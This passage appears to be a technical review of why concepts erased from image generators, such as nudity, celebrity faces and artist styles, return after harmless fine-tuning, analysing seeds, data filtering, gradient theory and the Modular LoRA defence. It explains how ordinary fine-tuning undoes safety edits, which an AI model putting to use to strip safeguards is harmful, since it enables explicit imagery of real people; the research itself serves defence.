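An erased concept can also reappear without any special test. A number called a seed determines the random noise each picture starts from. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, gave models with nudity erased 200 prompts, first with one fixed seed each and then with 20 seeds each. They measured how often the other seeds produced nudity from prompts that had produced none with the fixed seed.

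The rate was 1% for SalUn, 7% for ESD, 12% for Receler, 22% for MACE, 25% for UCE and 55% for Forget-Me-Not. They call this "probabilistic forgetting" and say it happens because erasure makes only a limited number of updates and draws its starting noise at random, so many updates go to noise that would not have produced the concept anyway. When they concentrated training on the noise most likely to produce nudity, the rate fell from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 12% to 6% for Receler.

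This finding affects how to read any score taken before fine-tuning. An average over many prompts is fairly reliable even with one seed. ESD, for example, failed on 14.0% of images with one seed and 12.75% with twenty. A clean result on a particular prompt is much less reliable, because a concept that appears in 5% of images will be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time. If a researcher picked prompts that looked safe, fine-tuned the model and tested them with new seeds, UCE's failure rate would appear to rise to 25% even if the fine-tuning had done nothing. A fair comparison uses many seeds, keeps them the same before and after fine-tuning, and does not select prompts by their first result.

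The finding only partly supports the idea that erasure hides a concept without removing it. It shows that the erasure was incomplete from the start, which is a simpler problem than a model that keeps the ability intact but no longer responds to the prompt. Some content that seems to re-emerge after fine-tuning may have been appearing already.

### Why surviving knowledge may not be enough

If hidden knowledge causes erased concepts to re-emerge, destroying that knowledge could prevent this, but it also damages other concepts. In the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75.0% for UCE, 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. SalUn did best with varied starting noise, but its FID was 22.97, against 17.83 for the unedited model. It is also unclear how much a developer should remove. Erasing Van Gogh's style completely might require damaging Edvard Munch's,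 and current methods cannot control this precisely.

A more serious objection is that even if a model retains an erased concept, fine-tuning on harmless pictures may not bring it back. Most of the tests above target the concept using optimised inputs, partial pictures or signals from the original model, while harmless fine-tuning does not target it. The tests with added noise and different seeds use none of these, but they leave the model's weights unchanged, so they do not show what further training would do.

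The fine-tuning results conflict with the simplest version of the hiding view. UCE showed the most surviving knowledge with optimised embeddings, but it was among the most stable methods under harmless fine-tuning. George and colleagues found that golf balls, which were also among the ten objects in the tests for surviving knowledge, returned far more often with ESD than with UCE. Aladawi and colleagues found that ESD-u lost its erasure of golf balls sooner than ESD-x, although ESD-x had about twice ESD-u's rate with optimised embeddings.

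These comparisons combine studies with different settings, and UCE did not erase golf balls in the first place in the rerun by Aladawi and colleagues. Still, if the amount of hidden knowledge were the main cause of re-emergence, UCE should have been one of the first methods to fail. The evidence fits better with the view that re-emergence requires both hidden knowledge and harmless training that changes the weights suppressing the concept.

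### Keeping the content out of pre-training

This view implies that developers should filter the content out of the training data, so that harmless fine-tuning would have no hidden ability to restore. However, the evidence on image models mostly concerns users who deliberately teach the model the missing content.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposal to leave all pictures of children out of the training data. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Using a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, the researchers found that fine-tuning on the kind of picture that had been filtered out removed nearly all the protection.

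Another experiment tested what perfect filtering could achieve, using a Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4 and so absent from its training data. Before fine-tuning, none of the prompts produced the character. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, the model drew it correctly, wearing glasses, in 87 of 100 images.

Ren and colleagues found the same with artistic style. They trained a model on about nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. They then trained a LoRA adapter to imitate an artist's style, using an average of 22 paintings. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitation to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.

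So filtering doesn't stop someone who has examples of the missing content, but this is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning, which supplies no such examples. The toy diffusion model in *Unstable Unlearning* came to produce a concept it had never been trained on, which suggests that filtering may still fail when the new data are very close to the missing content. A more realistic test would be to fine-tune the photograph-only model on new photographs and check whether it starts to produce Van Gogh's style on request.

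Evidence from language models is more direct. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to dangerous biology and some with that text filtered out. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles from WikiText. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous topic did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains LoRA adapters to disrupt a finished model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. The hiding view predicts this difference, because it holds that a safeguard added after training leaves the knowledge in the model.

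The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering medical content from training data becomes more effective as models grow. It made training their largest models 7,000 times less compute-efficient on that subject.

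The Pokémon result probably differs because of what the models had to learn. Given a few examples, an image generator can assemble a new character from shapes and colours it already draws, whereas a language model cannot work out a large body of biological facts from unrelated text. Image filtering may therefore be weak against deliberate retraining but still remain effective after harmless retraining.

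For the biology models, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no observed loss of other abilities, although the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. Rathi and Radford further reduced the loss of wanted abilities by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Wanted and unwanted content is harder to separate in images, because a model also learns about light, metal and hands from a photograph of a gun.

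Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, measured how filtering the training data affects a model's ability to match prompts. They used a collection of 12 million captioned images and marked eleven categories as restricted, which covered about 38% of the data. A model trained on everything produced restricted content on 29.06% of the prompts that asked for it, and scored 84.21 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images match detailed prompts. A model trained only on the remaining data produced restricted content on 0.11% of those prompts and scored 79.30. Filtering out a rarer category would probably lower the score less.

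Average scores can also miss narrower damage. Creţu and colleagues found few significant changes in overall image quality after filtering out children. But one of their two filtered models was worse at generating playgrounds, and the prompts "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women.

As a compromise, Sundara Rajan and colleagues let the model learn from the restricted pictures but store what is specific to them in a separate branch. They split each caption so that the shared part of the network receives only the harmless description, and they leave the branch out when the model is in use. This model produced restricted content on 1.63% of the relevant prompts and scored 82.31 on DPG-Bench. Separating the content after ordinary pre-training worked less well, even with all the original data available. Their main experiments test the model with prompts, including adversarial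 ones, so they don't show whether the separation survives later fine-tuning.

Both approaches require the developer to know what to restrict before pre-training begins. If a concept becomes a problem later, or the model is already trained, the developer must use erasure or retrain from scratch.

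## The view that ordinary training gradients reach the erased directions

Suriyakumar and colleagues use gradients to explain why harmless training on pictures of other things could change the weights that suppress a concept. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The researchers argue that gradients from new pictures will usually overlap somewhat with the directions that the erasure cleared, and that even a small overlap brings some of the concept back. Their proof uses a model that is far simpler than Stable Diffusion but can be solved exactly.

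### The linear diffusion model

In this model a single matrix W replaces the whole network. A picture x₀ is a list of d numbers, and its noisy version is

xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1−αₜ) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and αₜ is the signal level (not the guidance strength α used earlier). When αₜ is near 1 the input is mostly picture, and when it is near 0 the input is mostly noise. The model predicts the noise as Wxₜ, and training minimises

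Lₜ(W) = E ‖Wxₜ − ε‖²

The erased concept is a subspace C, a set of directions in the space of pictures. The projection P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies in C. The paper defines erasure as successful if P_C W = 0, so that the predicted noise has no component in C. The gradients from the individual fine-tuning pictures span a second subspace S, with projection P_S. The paper assumes that S and C are not orthogonal, because some accidental alignment is likely when there are many dimensions.

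Their measure of overlap, which they call leakage, is

γ = λ_min(P_S P_C P_S)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Each direction in S has some fraction of its squared length inside C, and γ is the smallest of these fractions. Proposition 5.1 then gives two lower bounds:

‖P_C ∇Lₜ‖ ≥ 2√(1−αₜ) · √γ

‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ 2√(1−αₜ) · √γ / (αₜλ_C + 1 − αₜ)

Here ∇Lₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and ΔW is the resulting weight change within C. λ_C is the largest variance that the fine-tuning pictures have in any direction inside C, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gradient bound describes how strongly training pushes on the erased directions, and the weight bound describes how far the weights move along them. The denominator of the weight bound comes from the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is low, a small gradient can produce a large weight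 change, an effect they call curvature-limited sensitivity. They conclude that directions in which the data vary little are highly sensitive to reactivation.

The proof of the gradient bound starts from the gradient, which equals 2A, where A = E[(Wxₜ − ε)xₜᵀ]. Since the gradient lies in S, the part of it inside C is at least √γ times its full size. After erasure, Wxₜ contributes nothing along any direction in C, so only the correlation between the noise and the noisy picture remains, with size √(1−αₜ). The weight bound uses the fact that the loss is quadratic in W, which gives an exact formula for the best length of one step against the gradient. That length is at least the gradient's size divided by 2(αₜλ_C + 1 − αₜ).

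That last division cancels the 2 in the gradient bound, so the published weight bound is twice what its proof supports. The proof also assumes a single step of ideal length, so a step taken with a lower learning rate can be shorter than either version of the bound.

### What the overlap term leaves out

Defining γ as a smallest eigenvalue is a bigger problem, because γ is zero whenever S contains a direction orthogonal to C, however much the other directions overlap with C. For example, if C is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and S is the plane of the first and second axes, then S contains all of C, but γ = 0 because the second axis is orthogonal to C. Both bounds then guarantee only that a size is at least zero, which is true of any size.

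This always happens when S has more dimensions than C, which should be the usual case, since fine-tuning pictures differ from one another in many ways and an erased concept can be narrow. S is also usually larger than C in the linear model itself, because the added noise points in every direction, so the gradients of individual noisy examples generally span the whole space. (Restricting γ to S is the more charitable reading. Read literally, as an eigenvalue of the full d by d matrix, γ is zero unless S and C both fill the space.) The proposition therefore doesn't show that any non-zero overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

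The mean squared cosine between two subspaces would be a more useful measure, because it is above zero whenever they overlap at all. *Erased but Recoverable* uses a measure of this kind to compare the main directions in an attention head's output before and after fine-tuning.

The gradient does reach the erased directions in this model, but for a reason unrelated to overlap. When P_C W = 0, the algebra in the proof gives the gradient exactly:

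P_C ∇Lₜ = −2√(1−αₜ) P_C

Neither S nor the fine-tuning data appears in this formula, so portraits, pictures of furniture and blank images would all give equally large gradients along the erased directions. This gradient therefore can't explain why some data are riskier than others.

### Weights can move without content returning

Both bounds describe weights, while a user cares about pictures. An illustration with a single direction shows how far apart the two can be. Let the fine-tuning data be centred on zero with variance s² in the erased direction. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, derive the best weight for such a model, which here is

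w = √(1−α) / (αs² + 1 − α)

Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the model's estimate of the clean picture. That estimate is the noisy input multiplied by an output share:

(1 − √(1−α) w) / √α = √α s² / (αs² + 1 − α)

The right-hand side holds at the best weight. At a signal level of α = 0.5 the numbers are as follows.

| Model | Weight | Output share |
|---|---|---|
| Erased, before fine-tuning | 0 | 1.41 |
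| Fine-tuned on data with s² = 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned on data with s² = 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on data with s² = 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

The weight changes in every case, and it changes most when the data do not vary in the erased direction. In that case, the model has learned to treat everything in that direction as noise, and its output keeps nothing there. Low-variance directions have the largest weight changes, as the proposition suggests, but they end up with the least content, so a large weight change is not a sign that the concept is returning.

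The s² = 1 row also confirms the missing factor of two. With only one direction, γ = 1, and the published bound requires the weight to move by at least 1.41. Training to the optimum moves it by 0.71, which matches the corrected bound.

The first row shows a problem with the definition of erasure. A model with zero weight predicts no noise and therefore removes none, so it passes the noisy input straight through and enlarges it. To draw nothing in the erased direction, the model needs a weight of 1/√(1−α). With erasure defined that way, the gradient inside C becomes

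P_C ∇Lₜ = 2αₜ P_C Σ / √(1−αₜ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the fine-tuning data. This gradient is zero when the new pictures do not vary within C. It supports a narrower claim than the original one, namely that harmless training brings content back to the extent that the harmless pictures vary in the erased directions.

### Why similar pictures are riskier

Merger and Goldt also show that samples from a fully trained linear model have almost the same mean and covariance as its training data. If a user fine-tuned such a model to the end, its output would vary in the erased directions about as much as the user's own pictures do. Portraits of other people presumably vary in many of the features that distinguish one celebrity's face, such as the shape of the jaw, while pictures of furniture mostly do not.

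High variance also makes training faster. The weight approaches its best value exponentially, at a rate proportional to αs² + 1 − α. In the illustration, a direction with variance 1 therefore trains twice as fast as one with variance 0. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) also derives faster convergence for high-variance directions. Since fine-tuning is usually short, this difference in speed should widen the gap between similar and dissimilar pictures.

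The linear model is therefore a reasonable account of why similarity matters, and it fits the experiments in which fine-tuning on portraits of some celebrities brought back others. But it cannot explain how a particular face returns when no fine-tuning picture shows it, because the output of a fully trained linear model varies only in the ways its new data vary. Explaining that return requires the surviving knowledge described in the previous section.

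The fine-tuning data do not always have to resemble the erased concept, either. In *Erased but Recoverable*, the erased concept was guns and the fine-tuning data were four pictures of a dog. The failure rate of ESD on the paper's basic test rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth training, but only to 6% with LoRA. Dogs and guns look little alike, so the DreamBooth result is hard to attribute to variation along gun-like directions.

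### What non-linear networks add

In the linear model, each output direction has its own weights, so training on everything outside C does not affect C. But a real network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on dogs can change how it handles guns.

Merger and Goldt compared trained U-Nets with the best linear model on small images. With more training data, the two became very similar for many directions and noise levels, but the difference grew for the main directions of variation at low noise. A concept such as a person's identity is also unlikely to correspond to fixed directions in image space, so the linear result may be least reliable for the content that developers most want to erase.

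Researchers on language models have tried to extend the idea to networks with shared weights by looking for sensitive directions in the space of weights. Accidental overlap between an update and these directions turns out to be a weak explanation. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a random update to n weights has only about k/n of its squared length in a given k-dimensional subspace. With 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion weights, that is one part in a million. Some overlap is almost certain, as Suriyakumar and colleagues assume, but it is almost certainly tiny.

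Springer and colleagues instead blame the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The gradient changes direction as the weights move, so training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions can turn towards them. Under their assumptions, early in training, the movement into those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety with its fourth power. Their theorem assumes that this turning occurs, and they did not measure it because doing so takes too much computation for large models.

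They did measure the overlap between the final weight change and the sensitive directions, for two language models and seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, greater overlap generally went with more harmful answers, although one dataset with harmful-looking gradients did not stand out. With LoRA there was no clear relationship, which is a serious gap for image generators because their users often train with LoRA. The overlap score can also be calculated only after training, so it cannot be used to warn users beforehand.

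In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use a kernel instead of a fixed subspace. The kernel is a table of inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on different inputs. A training example changes the answer to a test prompt only to the extent that the kernel links the two. If the same idea applies to image generators, similar captions could matter as well as similar pictures, because both affect the gradient. Their analysis assumes that the relative structure of the kernel stays roughly stable during training, whereas Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to directions that change. Both could be right for different lengths of training.

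The most informative experiment is in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ranked harmless examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradient from openly harmful data, then fine-tuned a language model on the 100 that matched least. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. Afterwards it answered 54.2% of them unsafely, compared with 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. A different ranking method also reduced the share of unsafe answers in two versions of the model but increased it in another, from 63.4% to 70.6%.

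Gradient similarity seems to affect how much damage fine-tuning does, but choosing low-similarity examples does not prevent the damage. This is strong evidence against using a similarity ranking as a safety check. It is weaker evidence against the gradient explanation itself, because the gradients of the lowest-ranked examples may still overlap with the harmful direction, and a ranking made before training cannot detect gradients that turn towards that direction later.

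### Testing the explanation on an image generator

Aladawi and colleagues came closest to testing this on Stable Diffusion. They recorded the network's internal activations for concepts related to the erased one and found the main directions in those activations. They then trained the erased model for 100 more steps, removing the part of each gradient that lay in those directions. When the related concepts were visually similar things such as pearls and eggs, golf balls erased with ESD-u returned at the fourth stage of fine-tuning instead of the first. When the related concepts were other sports balls, golf balls returned at the second stage. This agrees with the linear model, in which shared visual features matter and shared categories do not.

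However, they removed these directions from their own extra steps and left the user's later fine-tuning unrestricted, so the result does not show that blocking the user's gradients would prevent re-emergence. For golf balls erased with ESD-x, the method made no difference with any setting or choice of related concepts.

Other results suggest that whether fine-tuning undoes an erasure depends on more than whether the two change the same weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers of a UCE model, which contain all of UCE's edit, and the score for 100 erased celebrities stayed at 0.001. *Erased but Recoverable* froze the 30 most stable attention heads during erasure, to confine the erasure to the heads that fine-tuning changes most. The failure rate for guns after training on dogs was 6%, against 34% with no heads frozen, whereas it should have risen if fine-tuning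 simply overwrote whatever it changed. But freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, gave 4%, so the benefit on this test may come from limiting the erasure to fewer heads rather than from which heads are chosen.

A harmless update weakens an erasure when its gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of the erasure loss, because a step that lowers one loss then raises the other. (Aladawi and colleagues give this condition with the opposite sign.) Researchers could test the view directly by measuring this inner product at every step of an ordinary fine-tuning run, then repeating the run with the conflicting part of each gradient removed. They would need to recalculate the erasure gradient as the weights change, because its direction might turn in the way Springer and colleagues describe. They would also need a control run that removes a random component of the same size,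 since any restriction might slow re-emergence by slowing training.

If the concept returned in the control run but not in the run without conflicting gradients, that would directly support the gradient explanation. If it returned equally in both, step-by-step conflict with the erasure loss could not be the main cause. Researchers could then compare picture sets that match in subject, caption wording and size, and differ only in how strongly their gradients conflict with the erasure. This would show whether measuring this conflict can identify risky data in advance.

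## The case for a separate safety adapter

If training on harmless pictures weakens a model's safety change, one remedy is to remove that change during training. Kim and colleagues proposed this method, called Modular LoRA, in November 2024. They based it on their explanation of a problem in ordinary fine-tuning that they call "fine-tuning jailbreaking". In their view, the model forgets its safety training and also relearns the erased content, because the safety change is present during training and can be undone.

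### Unsafe images return before the new style arrives

Kim and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and then fine-tuned the model on Pokémon pictures, which show cartoon creatures and no people. Throughout training, they generated images from one fixed prompt, chosen because its images change visibly from photorealistic to cartoon. They used NudeNet to count the unsafe images and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a relative of FID that suits small samples, to measure how far the images still were from the Pokémon pictures.

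The share of unsafe images rose steeply in the early steps, while KID fell only gradually. In images saved every 200 steps, nudity likewise appeared before the cartoon style, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Kim and colleagues infer that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards the base model and only then towards the new style.

The order is suggestive, but the two curves are not directly comparable. KID has no threshold, but a detector switches from safe to unsafe at one, so a small change in the weights can cause a large jump in the flagged rate. The curves also come from a single prompt. Still, Suriyakumar and colleagues saw a similar early return with MACE, where some erased celebrities reappeared after 20 steps.

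Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ESD and SDD models on sets of between 5 and 848 Pokémon pictures and generated 1,000 images at each checkpoint from the country "body" prompts. With large sets, the share of images flagged kept climbing, to as much as 70% for SDD. With small sets, it rose sooner and then levelled off or fell as the model overfitted and produced little except the training pictures. Fine-tuning on only five pictures is therefore still a risk, and a user who stops early may stop when the flagged share is highest. A higher learning rate brought nudity back faster, while a lower one delayed it but also slowed the learning of the new style or made training unstable.

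SDD erased more thoroughly than ESD at first but lost more of its erasure. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that aggressive removal is brittle.

### Signatures in FLUX.1

They also tested a newer model, FLUX.1 [dev], by asking it for portraits signed by the artist. Before fine-tuning, 3% of the images had a signature. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures, none of which has a signature, 25% did. Training on drawings from the website Danbooru raised the figure to about 30%, but this is weaker evidence because a few of those drawings contain signatures or watermarks.

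FLUX.1's developer has not disclosed what safety training the model received, so nobody outside the company knows whether it suppressed signatures on purpose. Kim and colleagues treat the absence of signatures as the result of alignment. But drawings carry signatures far more often than photographs do, and a model that fine-tuning has pushed towards drawing may add them for that reason alone. Either way, the fine-tuning pictures did not teach the model to sign, so the ability must already have been in its weights.

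After 1,500 training steps, FLUX.1 also produced more explicit images from prompts about nudity. The evidence for this is a selection of examples from batches of 100 images, and a few images became less explicit. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) is more useful here because it applied a known safety edit before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning partly reversed the edit in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. In one test, 12 of the 43 images labelled safe before fine-tuning were labelled differently afterwards, though not always as "unsafe".

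### Which kind of fine-tuning does the damage

Both the erasure and the later fine-tuning can either change all the weights or be confined to a LoRA adapter. Kim and colleagues compared three of these four combinations, again using ESD and the Pokémon pictures. The figures are percentages before and after fine-tuning. The third column comes from a whole-image classifier, and the fourth from a detector of exposed body parts.

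| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Unsafe images | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.20 → 13.60 | 1.80 → 2.88 |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.20 → 8.92 | 1.80 → 2.28 |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90 → 20.02 | 0.74 → 5.78 |

The large rise occurred only when both the erasure and the later fine-tuning used LoRA adapters. When the erasure had changed all the model's weights, LoRA fine-tuning did almost no harm. Alam and colleagues report a similar result. ESD scored 0.950 for robustness after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.684 after full fine-tuning (higher means a more stable erasure), although their LoRA runs were also much shorter. The two studies therefore agree more than the third row suggests.

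Kim and colleagues explain that row by how much the LoRA version of ESD had initially removed. Another explanation is that a task adapter with the same shape as the safety adapter can represent the safety adapter's exact inverse, but cannot represent the inverse of an erasure spread across the full weight matrices.

The researchers added and subtracted the two adapters and found signs that the task adapter learns roughly the inverse of the safety adapter. They consider this the likely cause of re-emergence.

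### The procedure

Modular LoRA changes the order of work and leaves the training losses alone:

1. The developer trains the safety adapter ΔS on the frozen base model W0, using an erasure method such as ESD or SDD.
2. Before fine-tuning, the developer detaches ΔS, which leaves W0.
3. The user's pictures train the task adapter ΔF on W0 alone.
4. For generation, the program uses W0 + ΔS + ΔF.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of a safety-tuned model ends with a sum of the same form, but ΔS is present while ΔF is trained, so training can lower the loss by making ΔF cancel part of ΔS. Training can't lower the loss this way if ΔS is detached.

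The procedure needs no unsafe pictures, no extra loss term and no knowledge of what the user will train on. It does need an erasure method that works as an adapter, which takes some adjustment. To erase nudity, Kim and colleagues trained the LoRA version of ESD for 1,500 steps at ten times the learning rate of the full version. At that rate, the adapter for erasing an artist's style made the model draw meaningless geometric patterns, so they went back to the lower rate for that adapter.

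### Why detaching the adapter could help

A calculation with one weight illustrates how the safety change could disappear in ordinary fine-tuning but survive in modular fine-tuning. No one has fitted the calculation to a real image generator.

Let w0 be the base model's weight, s the safety change and u the change that would suit the new pictures best. Suppose the loss on the harmless pictures is quadratic with curvature h:

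L(w) = (h/2)(w − w0 − u)²

Each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the best weight by (1 − ηh). Write r = (1 − ηh)ⁿ for the product after n steps. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from w0 + s and ends at

w = w0 + rs + (1 − r)u

A share r of the safety change remains. With η = 0.1, this share after 20 steps is 12% if h = 1 and 82% if h = 0.1.

The task adapter is the end minus the start, or (1 − r)(u − s). It therefore contains the safety change with its sign reversed, at 88% of full size in the first case. Kim and colleagues believe they found this inverse.

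Training from w0 has no s in it. The task adapter is then (1 − r)u, and adding the safety adapter gives

w = w0 + s + (1 − r)u

with the safety change intact.

The same numbers can reproduce the order of events in the Pokémon experiment. If the curvature h is 1 in the direction of the safety change and 0.1 in the direction of the cartoon style, then after 20 steps the model has lost 88% of the safety change and learned only 18% of the style. With equal curvature, both would change at the same pace, so the diagnosis requires the safety direction to have the higher curvature, and nobody has measured whether it does.

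The argument depends on the assumption that the harmless data penalise ΔS, meaning that the loss on the new pictures rises when the developer adds the safety change. If h were zero, training would not change s, and detaching it would gain nothing. The assumption is plausible for a method such as ESD, because pre-training has already brought W0 to a low loss on ordinary pictures and a broad edit is likely to raise that loss a little. It is less plausible for UCE, whose edit acts mainly on the text vectors of the erased concept. Captions about other things barely involve those vectors, which may be part of why UCE has been so stable under harmless fine-tuning.

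The calculation also assumes a single weight with constant curvature, whereas real curvature differs between directions and changes during training. Li and colleagues give the general form of the factor r in their analysis of fine-tuning. It is a product with one term I − ηH for each step, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and it becomes (1 − ηh)ⁿ in the simpler case above. Kim and colleagues also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the percentages above cannot be used to estimate how many real steps an erasure would last.

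The illustration also shows that Modular LoRA fits the new pictures less well. After long training, ordinary fine-tuning reaches zero loss, while the modular model's loss stays at hs²/2. Ordinary fine-tuning erodes the safety change because doing so improves the fit to the new pictures, and Modular LoRA gives up that improvement. Any damage the safety adapter did to ordinary images before fine-tuning should also remain afterwards.

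### The nudity experiments

For the main test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of cartoon-style pictures. The Pokémon set has no people. The Naruto set comes from a Japanese cartoon series with human characters. For the third set, they selected 1,000 drawings from more than 10,000 on Danbooru, left out all nudity and checked the pictures and captions by hand. Some of these drawings still have sexual overtones, and they were included to test data near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training lasted 5,000 steps with four pictures per step.

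The flagged rate is the average over four sets of prompts. The two sets from *Six-CD* contain explicit requests for nudity, while I2P and the country "body" prompts do not. NudeNet flagged an image if it detected exposed genitals, buttocks, anus or female breasts with a confidence of at least 0.5.

| Erasure | Adapter | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
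| ESD | Ordinary LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| ESD | Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD | Ordinary LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| SDD | Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With ESD, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised the flagged rate by 12.6 percentage points and Modular LoRA by 1.6, so the modular procedure prevented 87% of the rise. With SDD it prevented all of it. (One entry looks wrong. The detailed results for ESD with ordinary LoRA on Danbooru average 27.8, where the summary has 25.3. The correction would move the 87% to 88%.)

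The comparison is fair because both procedures start from the same safety adapter and use the same pictures. Two erasure methods, three datasets and five prompt sets (the four above and a set of clean prompts) make 30 comparisons. Modular LoRA had the lower flagged rate in 28 of them and tied in one. In the remaining one, an ESD model fine-tuned on Naruto and tested on I2P, the rate was 13% with Modular LoRA and 11% with ordinary LoRA, up from 7%.

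Most users will write prompts like those in the clean set, which describe everyday human activities. On these prompts, ordinary LoRA training on Danbooru raised SDD's flagged rate from 1% to 19%, while Modular LoRA left it at 1%. The unedited model's rate rose from 14% to 23% after training on Danbooru. With ordinary LoRA, users of the SDD model who never asked for nudity would therefore have seen it nearly as often as with the unedited model after training.

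Modular LoRA prevented about 95% of the rise when averaged over Pokémon and Naruto, but the overall figure is lower because most of the remaining rise comes from Danbooru. On Pokémon, the ESD model's flagged rate fell below its starting point. Detaching the safety adapter stops ΔF from learning to cancel it, but ΔF can still learn things from the pictures that work against the adapter. Danbooru's suggestive drawings of people presumably overlap with the erased directions more than Pokémon's cartoon creatures do.

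SDD's fall from 3.7% to 1.8% isn't good evidence that fine-tuning made the model safer. The unedited model's rate also fell, from 56.5% to 50.8%, so the cartoon style may lead to less nudity or to fewer detections. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for exposed breasts, and Kim and colleagues warn against relying on small differences. The gap between 29.1% and 1.8% is far too large for such errors to explain.

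The rate also rose when both the erasure and the fine-tuning changed all the weights, from 11.5% to 27.4% for ESD and from 4.3% to 24.8% for SDD.

However, the main test leaves out the combination that had done best on the Pokémon pictures, an erasure across all the weights followed by LoRA fine-tuning. This combination is the simplest alternative to Modular LoRA, and a developer can use it without giving anyone the base model. It isn't always reliable, since erased celebrities returned almost completely when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on ESD models. But without that comparison, the 87% measures the advantage over a procedure that a careful developer might already have avoided.

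### Other harmful content

The second test covered harmful content more generally, using prompts from *Six-CD* and the Q16 detector to flag images. ESD was the only method tested. The detector flagged 41.4% of images before fine-tuning, 66.6% after ordinary LoRA and 48.7% after Modular LoRA. The increase was therefore 71% smaller with Modular LoRA (7.3 points) than with ordinary LoRA (25.2 points).

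The starting figure matters more here than the percentage prevented. ESD had only halved the unedited model's 82.0% rate of flagged images, and preserving an erasure can't improve it, so about four in ten images would have been flagged even with perfect preservation.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the detector, Q16, makes many mistakes, which adds further doubt. But the unedited model's rate fell only from 82.0% to 79.7% under the same fine-tuning, which suggests that the cartoon style had little effect on the detector and that the 71% figure is roughly right.

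### What the task adapter learns

A small DreamBooth experiment is the most direct test of the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues trained two task adapters on the same five photographs of a sneaker, one with the safety adapter attached and one without it. They then added each task adapter to the base model, without the safety adapter, and prompted it for nudity. Of the resulting images, 62% were harmful with the task adapter trained alongside the safety adapter, compared with 32% with the one trained without it.

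Since the safety adapter was absent in both cases, the difference must come from the task adapters. A model would not learn nudity from photographs of a sneaker, so the adapter trained on the safety-tuned model seems to have learned to counteract the erasure. The quadratic illustration predicts this, because adding (1 − r)(u − s) to the base model subtracts the safety change from a model that never had it, which pushes the model past its starting point in the unsafe direction. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning both restores and amplifies the harmful concept.

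The result comes from one object and one prompt, and the 32% flagged rate was measured without the safety adapter that a finished Modular LoRA model would have. If the result holds more widely, it matters in practice because people share task adapters online and attach them to other models. An adapter trained with no harmful intent on a safety-tuned model could make an unprotected model more likely to produce nudity.

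Kim and colleagues mention a more serious case but withhold the results for ethical reasons. After they used DreamBooth to train a safety-tuned model on pictures of one person's face, it could produce nude images of that person. There are no figures on whether Modular LoRA prevents this.

### The Van Gogh test

To test an artist's style, the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD, then generated 50 images for each of ten of his best-known paintings, using the titles as prompts. The CLIP score was 0.313 for the unedited model and 0.171 after erasure. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 0.199 on average, while fine-tuning with Modular LoRA lowered it to 0.165.

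A low score can mean either that the style is still gone or that the model draws the subject badly. The titles name subjects such as sunflowers, irises and a bedroom, and the CLIP score depends on those as well as on the brushwork. On the Pokémon set, the modular score dropped to 0.144, well below the score right after erasure. Poorer matches to the prompts are a more likely explanation than further erasure of the style.

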